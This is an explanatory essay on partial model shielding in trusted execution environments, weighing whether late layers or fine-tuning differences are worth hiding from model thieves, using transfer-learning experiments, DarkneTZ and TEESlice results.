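# What transfer learning shows about which neural network layers are worth shielding in secure hardware

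## Why only some layers are shielded, and what makes a layer worth shielding

Partial model shielding protects a neural network that runs on someone else's device. The network's owner places some of its layers in secure hardware, where the device's user cannot read them, and leaves the rest on the ordinary processor, where the user can. Companies want this protection because they increasingly build models into phones and other small devices instead of answering every request from a data centre. Running a model on the device gives faster answers and keeps personal data there, but it also gives a model that may have cost millions of dollars to train to people who might want to copy it without paying.

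A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using a table of weights, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the result on. A network with *L* layers therefore computes

$$f(x) = f_L(\dots f_2(f_1(x)) \dots)$$

Training produces the weights, and anyone who has all of them has the model. Early layers are those near the input, and late layers are those near the output. In an image classifier, the first layer works on pixels and the last scores each possible answer.

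Most model owners download a public model that was pre-trained on a large general dataset, then continue training it on a smaller dataset of their own. This second stage is called fine-tuning, and reusing what a network learned on one task for another is called transfer learning. Transfer-learning researchers found that in image networks, early layers are useful for many tasks while late layers are specific to one. This suggests that an owner who can hide only a few layers should hide the late ones. Whether that advice is sound depends on what an attacker can do without the hidden layers, which transfer-learning experiments do not measure directly.

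### What it costs to shield everything

The secure hardware is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose memory the device's owner cannot read, even with full control of the operating system. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds. Intel's SGX sets aside a protected part of a program's memory, called an enclave. Arm's TrustZone, the usual choice on phones, divides the whole machine into a normal world and a secure world.

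Putting the entire model in the TEE would remove the need to choose which layers to hide, but the standard objection is that it is too slow. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023), a study of attacks on partly shielded models, gives the slowdown as up to 50 times, citing *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018). The table in *Slalom*, however, lists an unprotected graphics processor (GPU) at 50 times or more the throughput of an SGX enclave, which makes 50 the minimum rather than the maximum. The enclave ran on one processor thread and had 128 MB of protected memory, for networks as large as 500 MB.

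Zhang and colleagues ran three image networks on a desktop computer with SGX and a GPU. The unprotected versions were between 36.56 and 75.53 times faster than the fully shielded ones. The fully shielded versions processed 1.55 to 7.67 images per second, while a real-time service needs about 30.

Most of this gap, though, comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU, and much less comes from isolation itself. The distinction matters now that some TEEs can use an accelerator. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) timed Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion weights, as it processed a 128-token prompt (a token is a word or part of one). This took 30.06 seconds on the CPU inside TrustZone and 1.94 seconds outside it, where the model could use a neural processing unit (NPU), the type of accelerator found in phones. TrustZone allows a secure NPU, but phone makers assign the NPU to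 the normal world at start-up because its driver's state is hard to switch back and forth.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TZ-LLM*, found a way to share it. A small driver of about a thousand lines launches the secure jobs from inside the TEE, while the full driver outside still handles scheduling and power management. Memory was the other obstacle, because TrustZone can protect only a few continuous regions of physical memory and a model of this size needs about 8 GB. A plain version of the system took 11.6 seconds to start, much of it spent clearing that space, reading the encrypted weights from storage and decrypting them. The improved system hides much of this delay by fetching the weights of later layers while it computes earlier ones, which is possible because the layers always run in the same order.

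Shielding a whole model now slows it far less than in the older literature, which reports fiftyfold slowdowns. Compared with an unprotected model that also loads its weights from flash storage, the first word of an answer arrived 5.2% to 28.3% later, averaged over each combination of model and benchmark, and generating the rest was 1.3% to 4.9% slower. Wu and colleagues, who also shield the whole model, lost 0.57% to 6.29% of generation speed.

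The comparison makes the new systems look somewhat better than they are. Compared with an unprotected model already loaded in memory, the system of Wang and colleagues has an overhead of 2.5 to 3.7 times on the first word in short chats, and 8.5 times in the worst case. With 512-token prompts the overhead drops to 13.0% to 18.9%, because the computation takes long enough to hide the loading. Wang and colleagues consider a preloaded model impractical on a phone because it takes too much memory, which seems fair. The gain in generation speed is also small. Without an accelerator, the plain CPU version inside the TEE was very slow at reading the prompt, but it was not far behind at generation, because generating one token at a time makes poor use of an NPU. The improvements therefore added only 0.9% to 23.2% to generation speed.

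Some model owners may also be unable to get these results. The two systems come from the same institute in Shanghai, share authors, and ran on development boards with modest NPUs. A faster NPU would probably leave less computing time to overlap with loading. Both systems require changes to the secure world's software, which an app developer normally can't make without the device's manufacturer. Both also exclude physical attacks, which is a problem when the suspected thief owns the phone, because TrustZone does not encrypt its memory.

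Shielding a whole model is still difficult on a personal computer. Ordinary consumer GPUs have no TEE, according to Li and colleagues, and Nvidia's H100, the data-centre GPU that has one, cost more than 15 times as much as a GeForce RTX 4090 in June 2024. Smaller devices have limited protected memory, which is why most methods split the model, according to *Amulet* (2025). The claim that shielding a whole model is infeasible is therefore now too strong for some phones, but on much other hardware, model owners still have to choose which layers to shield.

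### How an attacker copies a partly shielded model

Suppose an owner has shielded some layers of a model, the victim model. The attacker does not need to break into the TEE. In the attack that Zhang and colleagues used, the attacker instead builds a copy, the surrogate model, out of whatever lies outside:

1. Take a public model with the same architecture as the victim model, or an equivalent one. The exposed layers and the model's answers usually give enough away to identify it.
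2. Copy the victim's exposed layers into it. In the shielded positions, the public model's own layers stay where they are.
3. Send the victim model some inputs, record its answers, and train the assembled copy on them.

In symbols, let *S* be the set of shielded layers. The surrogate starts with the weights

$$\theta_i = \begin{cases} \theta_i^{\text{public}} & \text{if } i \in S \\ \theta_i^{\text{victim}} & \text{if } i \notin S \end{cases}$$

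and training then adjusts them until the surrogate's answers match the ones on record. Its accuracy on fresh examples of the victim's task is the attack accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can make fewer queries than 1% of the number of examples in the victim's training data. For a model trained on 50,000 images, that means fewer than 500 queries. They also assume that the victim model returns only a label, such as "cat", without its confidence, which would give the attacker more information per query. This second assumption has some support, since all 24 popular Android apps they checked returned only labels.

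Attack accuracy is judged against two extreme cases. In the white-box case, the owner shields nothing, and the attacker takes the model without any training. In the black-box case, the owner shields everything, so the attacker has nothing to copy in step 2 and must start from the plain public model and rely on the shielded model's answers. The attack accuracy in this case is called the black-box baseline. It is the best result partial shielding can achieve, because a useful model has to give its answers to users even when every layer is shielded.

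The baseline need not be close to zero. On UTKFace, a dataset of face photographs, the attacker who saw only labels still reached 45.41% accuracy with ResNet18, a common image network of 18 layers, against 90.78% in the white-box case. On CIFAR-100, small pictures in a hundred categories, the same two figures were 15.41% and 81.63%. This is a nuisance for comparisons. Zhang and colleagues report attack accuracy as a multiple of the black-box baseline, and by that measure a defence that does nothing whatever scores about 2.0 on the faces and 5.3 on CIFAR-100. A measure that uses both ends of the scale avoids this. Define the protected share of a shielded set *S* as

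$$\text{protected share}(S) = \frac{A_{\text{white-box}} - A_{\text{attack}}(S)}{A_{\text{white-box}} - A_{\text{black-box}}}$$

where each *A* is an accuracy. It is 0 when shielding *S* gains the owner nothing and 1 when it does as well as shielding the whole model.

SOTER, one of the defences in the study, shields a randomly chosen fifth of the layers and disguises the others by multiplying them by a number. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the attacker still reached 79.28%, so the protected share is (81.63 − 79.28) / (81.63 − 15.41), or about 0.04. For AlexNet, an older and smaller network, on the STL10 image dataset, SOTER held the attacker to 37.60%, between limits of 76.55% and 15.26%, which gives a share of about 0.64. It is therefore risky to apply a share measured for one defence, model and dataset to another.

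The share can be slightly above 1, and sometimes is in the data, when the attack on a partly shielded model does worse than the black-box attack. It also depends on the number of queries, because allowing more queries raises the black-box baseline and narrows the range that shielding could protect. The share doesn't account for how much computation moves into the TEE, so a set of layers with a share of 0.9 may be a poor choice if it takes most of the model's computation with it.

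### What makes a layer worth shielding

The layers that carry the model's specific value seem the natural ones for an owner to hide, but "carry the model's specific value" can mean at least three things. People arguing about which layers to shield often go wrong by switching between these meanings.

A layer may be valuable in the sense that it serves only the owner's task. Transfer-learning research is relevant to this kind of value because it distinguishes generic layers, whose features serve other tasks nearly as well as their own, from task-specific layers, whose features do not. Transfer experiments test whether a layer from the owner's network would be useful for someone else's task. But a thief wants to do the owner's task, and so needs to know whether a layer from someone else's network would be useful for it. The two questions may often have the same answer, but this is not guaranteed.

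A layer can also be valuable because it differs from anything in a public model. For a fine-tuned model, the fine-tuning difference, which is the victim's weights minus those of the public model it came from, measures this directly. Zhang and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning updates all the weights with private data, so every layer has some value in this sense, even a generic one, and they built a defence on that observation. However, if a layer's weights have changed only slightly, or in ways that hardly affect the output, the public version will serve a thief nearly as well.

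Finally, a layer may be hard to relearn, meaning that the attacker needs many answers from the victim model to train a replacement. Consider a last layer that turns 512 features into scores for 10 classes. It contains 5,130 numbers (5,120 weights and 10 offsets), is highly task-specific, and appears in no public model. Yet if the owner has exposed all the earlier layers, the attacker has the features this layer was trained on and only has to learn which features go with which label. A few hundred answers may be enough to learn most of this. The layer might therefore be barely worth shielding in this third sense, even though it is well worth shielding in the first two.

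The owner needs a test that follows the attack. However distinctive a layer looks on its own, shielding it helps against copying only if the attacker has no good public substitute for it and cannot relearn it with a small number of queries. The first condition concerns step 2 of the attack, where the attacker fills the gap with a public layer. That substitute is good if the surrogate performs nearly as well with it as the victim model does. The second condition concerns step 3, where relearning succeeds if it brings the surrogate to that same level of performance.

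Whether a layer serves one task or many can only be indirect evidence about whether to shield it, because the test does not include this property. A generic layer is more likely to have a public substitute, which would be a reason to leave it exposed. Being task-specific is weaker evidence that a layer is worth shielding, because it does not show how hard the layer would be to relearn.

The test is also harder to apply when an owner shields several layers together. An attacker might be able to relearn any one of five layers from a few hundred answers but not all five at once, so judging each layer separately could undervalue the set. The protected share is therefore defined for a set of layers.

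All of this concerns copying the model. Some systems shield early layers to hide the user's input instead, which Tramèr and Boneh treat as a separate goal from hiding the model.

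## The case for shielding the late layers

The argument for hiding the late layers begins with how little an owner gains by using secure memory to hide the first one. An image network trained on almost any collection of photographs ends up with a first layer that detects edges at various angles and blobs of colour. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) reports that this is so common that researchers who find anything else there suspect a software bug. Every public model trained on photographs therefore contains a usable first layer, and an attacker can use it in place of the hidden one and lose almost nothing.

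Late layers are harder for an attacker to replace with layers from a public model. Suppose a company's model sorts photographs of circuit boards into twelve kinds of fault. Its last layer has one set of weights for each fault, and no public model has been trained to tell those faults apart. The attacker can download a last layer that recognises cats and lorries, but that layer won't distinguish circuit board faults.

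The argument also implies that exposing the early layers costs the owner nothing. Suppose the first *k* of a network's *L* layers are perfectly generic, so that the public versions serve the owner's task exactly as well as the owner's own. An attacker who copies those *k* layers has gained only what the public model already supplied, and will do no better than an attacker who sees nothing but the model's answers. In terms of the protected share, which is 1 when shielding some layers works as well as shielding them all, the argument predicts

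$$\text{protected share}(\{1,\dots,k\}) \approx 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{protected share}(\{k+1,\dots,L\}) \approx 1$$

The second prediction can hold even if the late layers are easy to relearn. The attacker who copied the generic layers and the black-box attacker both have to relearn the late layers from the same starting point, so the black-box baseline already reflects how easy they are to relearn.

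Much depends on *k*. The argument supports hiding every layer after the last generic one, not just the last layer, and this is practical only if few layers remain. If the middle layers have also adapted to the owner's task, leaving them exposed gives the attacker information that no public model contains and that may be enough to relearn the last layer.

### How DarkneTZ chose its layers

*DarkneTZ* (2020) describes a system that runs a network's last layers inside TrustZone and the rest outside it. The team had to choose which layers to protect because they had only 16 MiB of secure memory, which would hold about four million four-byte weights if it stored nothing else. They cited Yosinski and colleagues' finding that features become more specific towards the output, along with evidence that the last layer reveals the most about the training data.

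That evidence concerns membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a particular example was in the training data. This matters when the examples are, say, patients' scans. Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Characterizing and Limiting Information Exposure in DNN Layers*, a forerunner of DarkneTZ, had estimated the risk layer by layer. They trained VGG-7, a small image network, on half of a dataset. Then they took one layer at a time and trained it further while the other layers stayed frozen, once on the same half and once on the whole dataset. After each run they computed the network's average error on the second half minus its average error on the first. A large gap means that the network treats pictures from its training data differently from other pictures, and membership inference exploits exactly that. They defined the risk of a layer as

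$$R = \frac{\epsilon_s - \epsilon_b}{\epsilon_s}$$

where $\epsilon_s$ is the gap after further training on the first half only and $\epsilon_b$ is the gap after further training on everything.

The risk was lowest in the first layer and rose through the network to a peak at the last convolutional layer, where it was 0.63 on two sets of small grey pictures (handwritten digits and clothes) and 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. Mo and colleagues suggest that the generic-to-specific pattern might explain this rise: the first layers store things like colours and corners, and the last layers store details that can identify a single image. They did not test this explanation. Shielding the last layers added less than 2% to the running time on a Raspberry Pi, even though the device was training those layers as well as running them.

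DarkneTZ's tests also supported shielding the late layers. Hiding the last layer cut the precision of a membership inference attack to about 50%, roughly what guessing achieves, while hiding the first layers barely changed it.

These are good reasons for shielding late layers if the aim is to protect the people in the training data, but weaker ones if the aim is to stop someone copying the model. A last layer can reveal who was in the training data through small quirks in its weights. A thief doesn't need those quirks, because a replacement layer that gives the same answers without them is just as good a copy. Zhang and colleagues add that DarkneTZ's tests assumed a naive attacker, one who does not start from a public model. Those tests therefore could not show whether public layers can stand in for hidden ones, which the substitution argument depends on.

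### The transfer experiment

Yosinski and colleagues wanted to find out where in a network the features change from general to specific. They defined generality by use: features learned on task A are general to the extent that they also work for task B. To get two comparable tasks, they took the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and split them at random into two halves of 500 classes and about 645,000 images each. On each half they trained an eight-layer network of the AlexNet type, which took about nine and a half days on a GPU. Then, for each *n* from 1 to 7, they built a transfer network:

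1. Copy the first *n* layers of the network trained on half A.
2. Freeze them, so that further training cannot change them.
3. Fill the remaining 8 − *n* layers with random weights and train those on half B.

If the transfer network does as well as a network trained on B from the start, the first *n* layers are general, at least for B. If it does worse, some of what those layers learned is specific to A.

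The network trained on B from the start classified 62.5% of new images correctly. Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly. Copying three layers caused a slight drop in accuracy, and copying four to seven caused a larger one. This pattern fits the late-layer argument, with *k* at about 2 or 3 out of 8.

The size of the drop gives the argument less support. With seven layers copied, accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points, so a network whose first seven layers had not been trained on the target classes still kept nearly nine-tenths of the accuracy. These layers are therefore only modestly task-specific when the tasks are similar.

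Yosinski and colleagues had split the ImageNet classes at random, so the two halves were similar. ImageNet has 13 classes from the cat family, for example, and each half would get six or seven of them, so both networks learned features for recognising cats. When they instead put 551 classes of man-made things in one half and 449 classes of natural things in the other, the drop in accuracy with seven layers copied grew from 8 points to 25. How generic a layer is therefore depends on the task it is being reused for, and an owner whose task is very different from those the public models were trained on will have more layers that those models cannot replace.

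Even a distant public model was better than none, however. When Yosinski and colleagues used random weights in the first layers instead of copied ones, accuracy fell quickly, and with three or more such layers it was close to chance. They warn that the random networks might have worked with better settings. Still, a network needs its early layers, even though edge detectors are ubiquitous and such layers are easy to download.

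In another version of the experiment, the copied layers could change during training on B. These networks did better than the ones trained on B from the start, by 1.6 points on average over all values of *n* and by 2.1 points when at least five layers came from A. Extra training time does not explain the gain, because networks that started from layers trained on B and trained for equally long did not show it. The gain surprised Yosinski and colleagues because B was a large dataset, and transfer was thought to help mainly when data is scarce.

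This helps a thief, because a layer from another task may be a poor substitute while it stays frozen but a good starting point once training can change it. That was true of late layers too, since keeping more of them helped slightly. The circuit-board thief was wrong to discard all the layers that recognised cats and lorries, because only the final scoring layer is useless and the one before it may save some work.

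### Reading the control as an attack

The drop in accuracy in the transfer networks has two possible causes. The copied features might suit A better than B, or cutting a trained network in two might do damage regardless of the task, because each layer has adjusted to its neighbours. To separate these causes, Yosinski and colleagues ran a control in which the copied layers came from a network trained on B. They froze the first *n* layers, reset the rest to random weights, and trained those on B again. Because the copied layers were already trained for B, any drop in accuracy must come from the cut.

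The retrained network was as good as the original when one or two layers were kept. It was worse with three to five kept, particularly with four and five. With six or seven kept, accuracy was nearly back to its original level.

Yosinski and colleagues call the cause fragile co-adaptation. During the original training, neurons in neighbouring layers come to depend on each other. If the neurons on one side are frozen and those on the other are erased, retraining may fail to recover the erased side, even though the original training learned both sides together. The problem fades near the output, they argue, because there is less to relearn. They therefore attribute most of the drop in transfer performance at layers 3 to 5 to lost co-adaptation, and most of the drop at layers 6 and 7 to task-specific features.

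| Layers kept (*n*) | Layers retrained | Kept layers from the other task | Kept layers from the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2–8 or 3–8 | almost no loss | no loss |
| 3 | 4–8 | slight loss | some loss |
| 4–5 | 5–8 or 6–8 | larger loss, mostly from co-adaptation | largest loss |
| 6–7 | 7–8 or 8 only | larger loss, mostly from specific features | nearly restored |

Yosinski and colleagues used two set-ups that resemble attacks, although they were not studying theft. The transfer network can be read as a test of whether an attacker who cannot see the victim's early layers can use public ones instead. The control can be read as a test of whether an attacker who has copied the victim's exposed early layers can relearn the hidden late ones.

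When Yosinski and colleagues moved layers 1 to 7 to another task, accuracy fell, mostly because the features were too specific to the original task. When they erased layers 7 and 8 and retrained them on top of the original first six, accuracy was nearly restored. So layer 7 was task-specific, but the network could relearn it almost completely. Layer 8, which is task-specific by construction because it contains the class scores, was just as easy to relearn. The argument for shielding late layers is strongest for the last one or two, but the retraining control suggests that hiding only those may protect very little.

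An owner would probably not do better to cut the network in the middle, where retraining failed to recover full accuracy, or at least not for that reason. The loss appeared only while the kept layers were frozen. When Yosinski and colleagues let them train along with the new ones, accuracy returned to about the original level. An attacker has no reason to freeze any layers, and the attack of Zhang and colleagues trains the whole assembled copy.

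The experiment differs from real attacks in two other ways. An attacker facing hidden early layers could still copy the victim's late layers, whereas the transfer network had to learn its late layers from scratch. Much more important, the control used the full training set of about 645,000 labelled images. With that much data, retraining rebuilt the missing layers without any loss even when only one or two of the eight were kept. This doesn't make hiding seven layers pointless, because someone who has all the owner's data can train the model without stealing it. The control therefore shows that the exposed layers contain enough for the last two to be rebuilt, but it does not show how many examples the rebuilding takes.

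### The defenders' reply

A defender of late-layer shielding can argue from that gap. For the network trained on half of ImageNet, the 1% query limit that Zhang and colleagues assume would allow under 6,450 queries, or about 13 for each of its 500 classes. The last layer in the standard AlexNet takes 4,096 features, so with 500 classes it has about two million weights. Thirteen labels per class seems like too little data to set that many weights well.

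A side experiment by Yosinski and colleagues gives the reply some support. They trained their network from scratch on all 1,000 classes, using datasets of different sizes. Its accuracy was 55.2% with the full 1,300 images per class and 38.4% with 250, and with 100 it did no better than guessing. They did not adjust the training settings for the smaller datasets, and doing so would surely have helped. But learning all eight layers from scratch with 13 labels per class looks hopeless.

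Returning only labels matters as well, and for the last layer the reason is simple algebra. Suppose *h* is the list of features that enters the last layer. The layer computes its scores as

$$z = Wh + b$$

with *W* the table of weights and *b* the offsets. If every earlier layer is exposed, the attacker can compute *h* for any image. If the model also returned its scores, each query would give one linear equation for every class, and 4,097 sufficiently varied queries would determine *W* and *b* exactly. That is within the budget of 6,450. A label such as "cat" only tells the attacker that the cat score was the highest, which is a set of inequalities. The attacker can narrow the weights down with many of these but cannot solve for them.

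The reply is right that queries should be the measure, but it is less convincing about how scarce they are. A cloud provider can notice a customer who sends thousands of odd requests, but here the model runs on the attacker's own phone. At 30 images per second, the rate a real-time app needs, 6,450 queries take under four minutes, and 645,000 take about six hours. The model's owner could have the TEE stop answering after a set number of queries, but an honest user with a live camera app would reach that limit just as fast. Having to find enough suitable images could slow the attacker down more. This is hardly an obstacle if the model classifies everyday photographs, but it might be a serious one for a specialised task, since pictures of cats will not reveal much about a classifier of circuit-board faults.

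The attacker also does not need the original two million weights, only a layer that usually gives the same label as the original. A few labels per class could be enough to train one if the exposed layers already sort the images into well-separated groups. Zhang and colleagues held their attacker to both limits, and it still came close to white-box accuracy when only the last layer was hidden, as one would expect if the exposed layers did most of the sorting.

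### Whether newer networks show the same pattern

Later work mostly agrees that early layers hold more general features and late layers more specialised ones, although a rule drawn from AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012, might not hold for networks several times as deep. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) tested this using module criticality, a measure of how much performance suffers when one part of a trained network is moved back towards its starting weights. The results on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, fit this pattern.

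*What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) compared ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, before and after fine-tuning on medical data. The network's features stayed broadly similar except in the final layers, which had to adapt to the new task. With more medical data, however, the changes began closer to the input. This is a problem for a fixed rule such as "hide the last layer", because an owner with a large private dataset, who presumably has the most to lose, would have adapted more of the network and so would need to hide more of it.

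There is also direct evidence that networks sort images into groups. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) attached a linear probe to every layer of several trained networks. A linear probe is a single new layer trained to classify images from the features at that point. In VGG-19, a 19-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the probe on layer 7 already reached 98% of the network's final accuracy. In ResNet-34, which has 34 layers, the probes passed 95% at layer 20 and 98% at layer 29. The paper calls the remaining layers the tunnel. There, images of the same class move closer together and the classes move further apart, until the features vary in only about as many directions as there are classes.

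The tunnel layers were also worse for other tasks. When Masarczyk and colleagues trained probes on ten CIFAR-100 classes that the network had never seen, accuracy usually peaked just before the tunnel and then declined. The tunnel layers are therefore task-specific in the sense that matters for transfer learning, so the argument for shielding late layers implies that an owner should hide them. But hiding layers 8 to 19 of that VGG-19 would leave exposed the features from which one linear layer can recover nearly all the network's accuracy on its original task.

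Masarczyk and colleagues also reset the tunnel layers to their values from before training, and performance fell sharply. The network needs trained tunnel layers, even though a thief can replace them with something much simpler. Measuring how much accuracy falls when a layer is damaged would make these replaceable layers look vital, so it would be a poor guide to what to shield.

The probes, like the control, learned from the full training data, so they do not show how many queries an attacker would need either. But they make it more plausible that a few would be enough, because tighter groups take fewer labels to identify. The features are most tightly grouped just before the last layer, so an owner who hides only that layer exposes them where they are easiest for an attacker to use. Hiding the entire tunnel would at least force the attacker to work with looser groups.

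The later experiment most similar to the control is in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), a study of how networks lose an old skill while learning a new one. A network learned one part of CIFAR-10 and then another. The experimenters froze the early layers as they stood after the second task, reset the later layers to their weights from after the first, and retrained the later layers on the first task. Retraining just the last couple of layers nearly restored the original accuracy. This fits the AlexNet result but does not replicate it, because the later layers started from their own old weights, which a thief would not have, and the frozen layers had since trained on something else, which should have made recovery harder. None of these studies erases the late layers of a newer network and retrains them from random weights, so the control result still comes from a single old architecture,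 and the probes are its best indirect support.

Other results cast doubt on the claim that late layers are always specific. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, suspected that tiny images and few classes partly caused the tunnel. They trained 64 networks under varied conditions and probed the layers of each on eight unfamiliar datasets. To find the share of transfer accuracy each network retained, they divided the probe accuracy at the second-to-last layer by the best accuracy at any layer. By this measure, 39 networks lost more than a fifth of their transfer accuracy in the late layers, while 4 lost almost nothing. More classes, higher resolution and augmentation (random cropping and flipping of the training images) all reduced the loss. Augmentation alone raised the average share retained from 64.26% to 78.41%.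 In one 17-layer network, the decline began at layer 9 when the images were 32 pixels wide and at layer 13 when they were 224.

Harun and colleagues also examined widely used public models trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found no such decline except in ResNet-50. Yosinski and colleagues did see transfer get worse from layer 3 onwards on ImageNet, but their experiment measured something different. They retrained all the layers above the cut, so a network with two copied layers had six more in which to build the features it needed, whereas a probe adds only one. Early features do badly on a probe, however general they are, because they need more processing than one layer can do. Probe accuracy can therefore keep rising towards the output even while the features gradually become more specific.

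This weakens the contrast between early and late layers as candidates for shielding. If the second-to-last layer of a good public model works about as well on unfamiliar tasks as any other layer, then public models offer usable features at almost every depth, and only the final scoring layer reliably lacks a public substitute. Shielding only that layer also leaves an attacker the least to relearn, because every layer before it is exposed.

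The claim that early layers are always generic has exceptions, mainly where the inputs are not photographs. Huang, Pan and Lei (2019), in *What, Where and How to Transfer in SAR Target Recognition*, applied the same kind of transfer test to synthetic aperture radar, which forms images from reflected radio waves. They report that conclusions about natural images do not fully carry over, and they cite earlier researchers who doubted that even early-layer features from ordinary photographs would help with radar. The owner of a radar model might therefore have early layers worth hiding, because nothing in the usual public models can replace them. This advantage may not last, because Huang and colleagues released a model pre-trained on radar images and reported that it transferred well to recognising ships and other targets.

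## The case for shielding whatever differs from the public model

Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight, so the owner's private contribution is not confined to one end of the network, as a rule based on depth assumes. Zhang and colleagues trace the basic weakness of partial shielding to the fact that owners train first and decide what to hide afterwards. On this view, the owner should hide the difference between the fine-tuned and public weights, wherever in the network it lies, instead of choosing layers by depth.

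Let $\Delta_i$ be the change fine-tuning makes to the weights of layer *i*. An attacker who copies an exposed layer gets $\theta_i^{\text{public}} + \Delta_i$ instead of $\theta_i^{\text{public}}$. If $\Delta_i$ is zero in every exposed layer, the attacker gains nothing by copying those layers, and the protected share should be about 1, whether or not the layers are generic.

Owners can try to shield only what differs from the public model in two ways. eNNclave, TEESlice and Gecko fix in advance which weights training on the private data may change. TensorShield searches a finished model for the differences a thief would need.

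### Leaving the early layers public

eNNclave, a 2020 system by Schlögl and Böhme, is the simplest of the four. Its early layers come from a public model, stay unchanged and run outside the TEE. Private data trains only the late layers, which run inside.

Zhang and colleagues tested a literal version of the late-layer argument by putting only the last layer in the TEE and using a public backbone (the body of a pre-trained network, without its scoring layer) for the rest. Accuracy fell by 34% on average across all their models and datasets, so the public early layers did not serve the owner's task as well as fine-tuned ones do. Few owners would accept that loss to stop copying.

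A loss of this size implies that the layers before the last one were not fully generic for these tasks, and that fine-tuning had improved accuracy a lot by adapting them. An owner who exposes fine-tuned early layers therefore reveals something that the public model lacks. But the test swaps all the layers except the last at once, so it cannot show which of them needed adapting. The first two might still be generic, as they were in Yosinski and colleagues' transfer experiment.

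The 34% figure is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues describe it as about ten times the loss from their own system, but they put that loss at 0.34%, a hundredth of 34%, so one of the numbers may be wrong. They do not say whether they retrained the last layer on the public features. If they attached the victim's last layer to a backbone it was not trained with, part of the loss came from the mismatch. An owner who kept several late layers private instead of one would presumably lose less.

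### Attaching private slices across the network

TEESlice, the system that Zhang and colleagues propose, also leaves the public model unchanged, but it lets private data influence the network at many depths. The owner builds the protected model as follows:

1. Take a public model as the backbone and freeze its weights. Zhang and colleagues used ResNet18 for this, whatever the architecture of the original victim model.
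2. Attach small private layers, called slices. Each slice takes the output of one backbone layer and feeds a later one, and there is a slice for every pair of layers less than three apart. A slice is 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it connects to.
3. Multiply the output of each slice by a number, its importance scalar, and train the slices and scalars together on the private data. The training objective penalises complexity as well as wrong answers.
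4. Remove the slices whose scalars are below 0.05, then prune in rounds. In each round, measure the accuracy. If it is still high enough, save the model and remove the few slices with the smallest scalars. Retrain, and repeat.

"High enough" means above

$$A_{\text{min}} = (1 - \delta) \, A_{\text{victim}}, \qquad \delta = 0.01$$

so a victim model with 90% accuracy sets the limit at 89.1%. The last saved model goes onto the device. Its slices run in the TEE, along with the backbone's simple non-linear functions, and the GPU runs the backbone's linear layers.

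With TEESlice, the owner doesn't have to guess how much of the model to hide. Under ordinary shielding, a thief can copy any layer moved out of the TEE, and only a trial attack will show how much that helps the thief. TEESlice keeps all the private weights in the slices, which stay inside the TEE. Pruning the slices reduces computation without exposing any of those weights, so the owner can prune as far as accuracy allows.

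Hiding the slices' weights would not be enough if the GPU could see the numbers passing in and out of them. An attacker could record the inputs and outputs of a slice and relearn it on its own, which is much easier than learning it from the final answers. TEESlice therefore masks the numbers. Let *h* be the features that the TEE wants the GPU to process with a linear layer *g*. The TEE adds a random mask *r*, and because *g* is linear it can remove the effect of the mask afterwards:

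$$g(h + r) - g(r) = g(h)$$

Suppose the layer just multiplies by 3, the feature is 5 and the mask is 40. The GPU receives 45 and returns 135. The TEE subtracts 120, which it computed beforehand as 3 × 40, and gets 15. The real system uses whole numbers modulo a large prime, so that a masked feature reveals nothing about the original. A separate random check lets the TEE detect a GPU that returns false results.

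Each mask can be used only once, and computing *g*(*r*) takes as much work as running the layer, so the TEE needs a stock of masks. Reviewers worried that heavy use would exhaust it. Zhang and colleagues reply that the vendor can send a new batch when the stock runs low, or the TEE can compute more in an offline phase. Either would work, but both are harder on a phone that is often disconnected or busy.

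### What the slices cost and how well they protect

In 12 tests of three networks on four datasets, the shielded part made up 4.95% of the model's arithmetic on average. The share ranged from 0.34% for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 to 12.48% for AlexNet on both CIFAR datasets. In the journal version, Li and colleagues added two larger networks and got an average of 3.44%. Shielding layers from either end usually required hiding most of the network to reach the same protection.

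A small share of the arithmetic can still take up most of the running time. Zhang and colleagues found that the slices took 40.49% of the running time, data transfer between the TEE and the GPU took 35.61%, and the non-linear functions took 20.96%. The GPU did nearly all the arithmetic but took only 2.84% of the time.

On a desktop computer, TEESlice processed 41.29 to 85.79 images per second, which is above the 30 that a real-time service needs and on average 18.37 times the speed of a fully shielded model. It was still much slower than running without protection. ResNet18 processed 288.56 images per second unprotected and 46.63 to 65.24 with TEESlice, a slowdown of 4.4 to 6.2 times.

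Attack accuracy averaged 1.23 times the black-box baseline. Expressed as the protected share, the 12 results averaged about 0.93 and ranged from 0.79 to 1.09. On the two larger networks, ResNet34 and VGG19, attack accuracy was 1.45 times the baseline. Membership inference did no better than guessing on any of them.

The results fall a little short of the share of 1 that the formal argument predicts, and the reason is not obvious. The exposed weights cannot be the cause, because they are public. The attacker's knowledge of where the slices were and how they were built does not seem to explain the gap either, since an attacker who knew only the backbone did about as well. Some of the gap may be noise. Two versions of the attack on ResNet18 models used a public ResNet18 as the surrogate, yet on CIFAR-100 the surrogate reached 18.33% in one and 7.78% in the other.

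Zhang and colleagues also gave the attacker far more data than their usual limit allows. They compared TEESlice with full shielding on CIFAR-100, varying the number of queries from 50 to 30,000, more than half of the training set. The difference between the two was not statistically significant (p = 0.81). A large leak would probably have shown up, though this result does not prove that the two are equal.

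The protected models were nearly as accurate as the originals. Zhang and colleagues report an average relative loss of 0.34%, excluding AlexNet. They exclude AlexNet because the ResNet18 backbone is a stronger network, so its accuracy mostly rose, for example from 83.71% to 86.37% on CIFAR-10.

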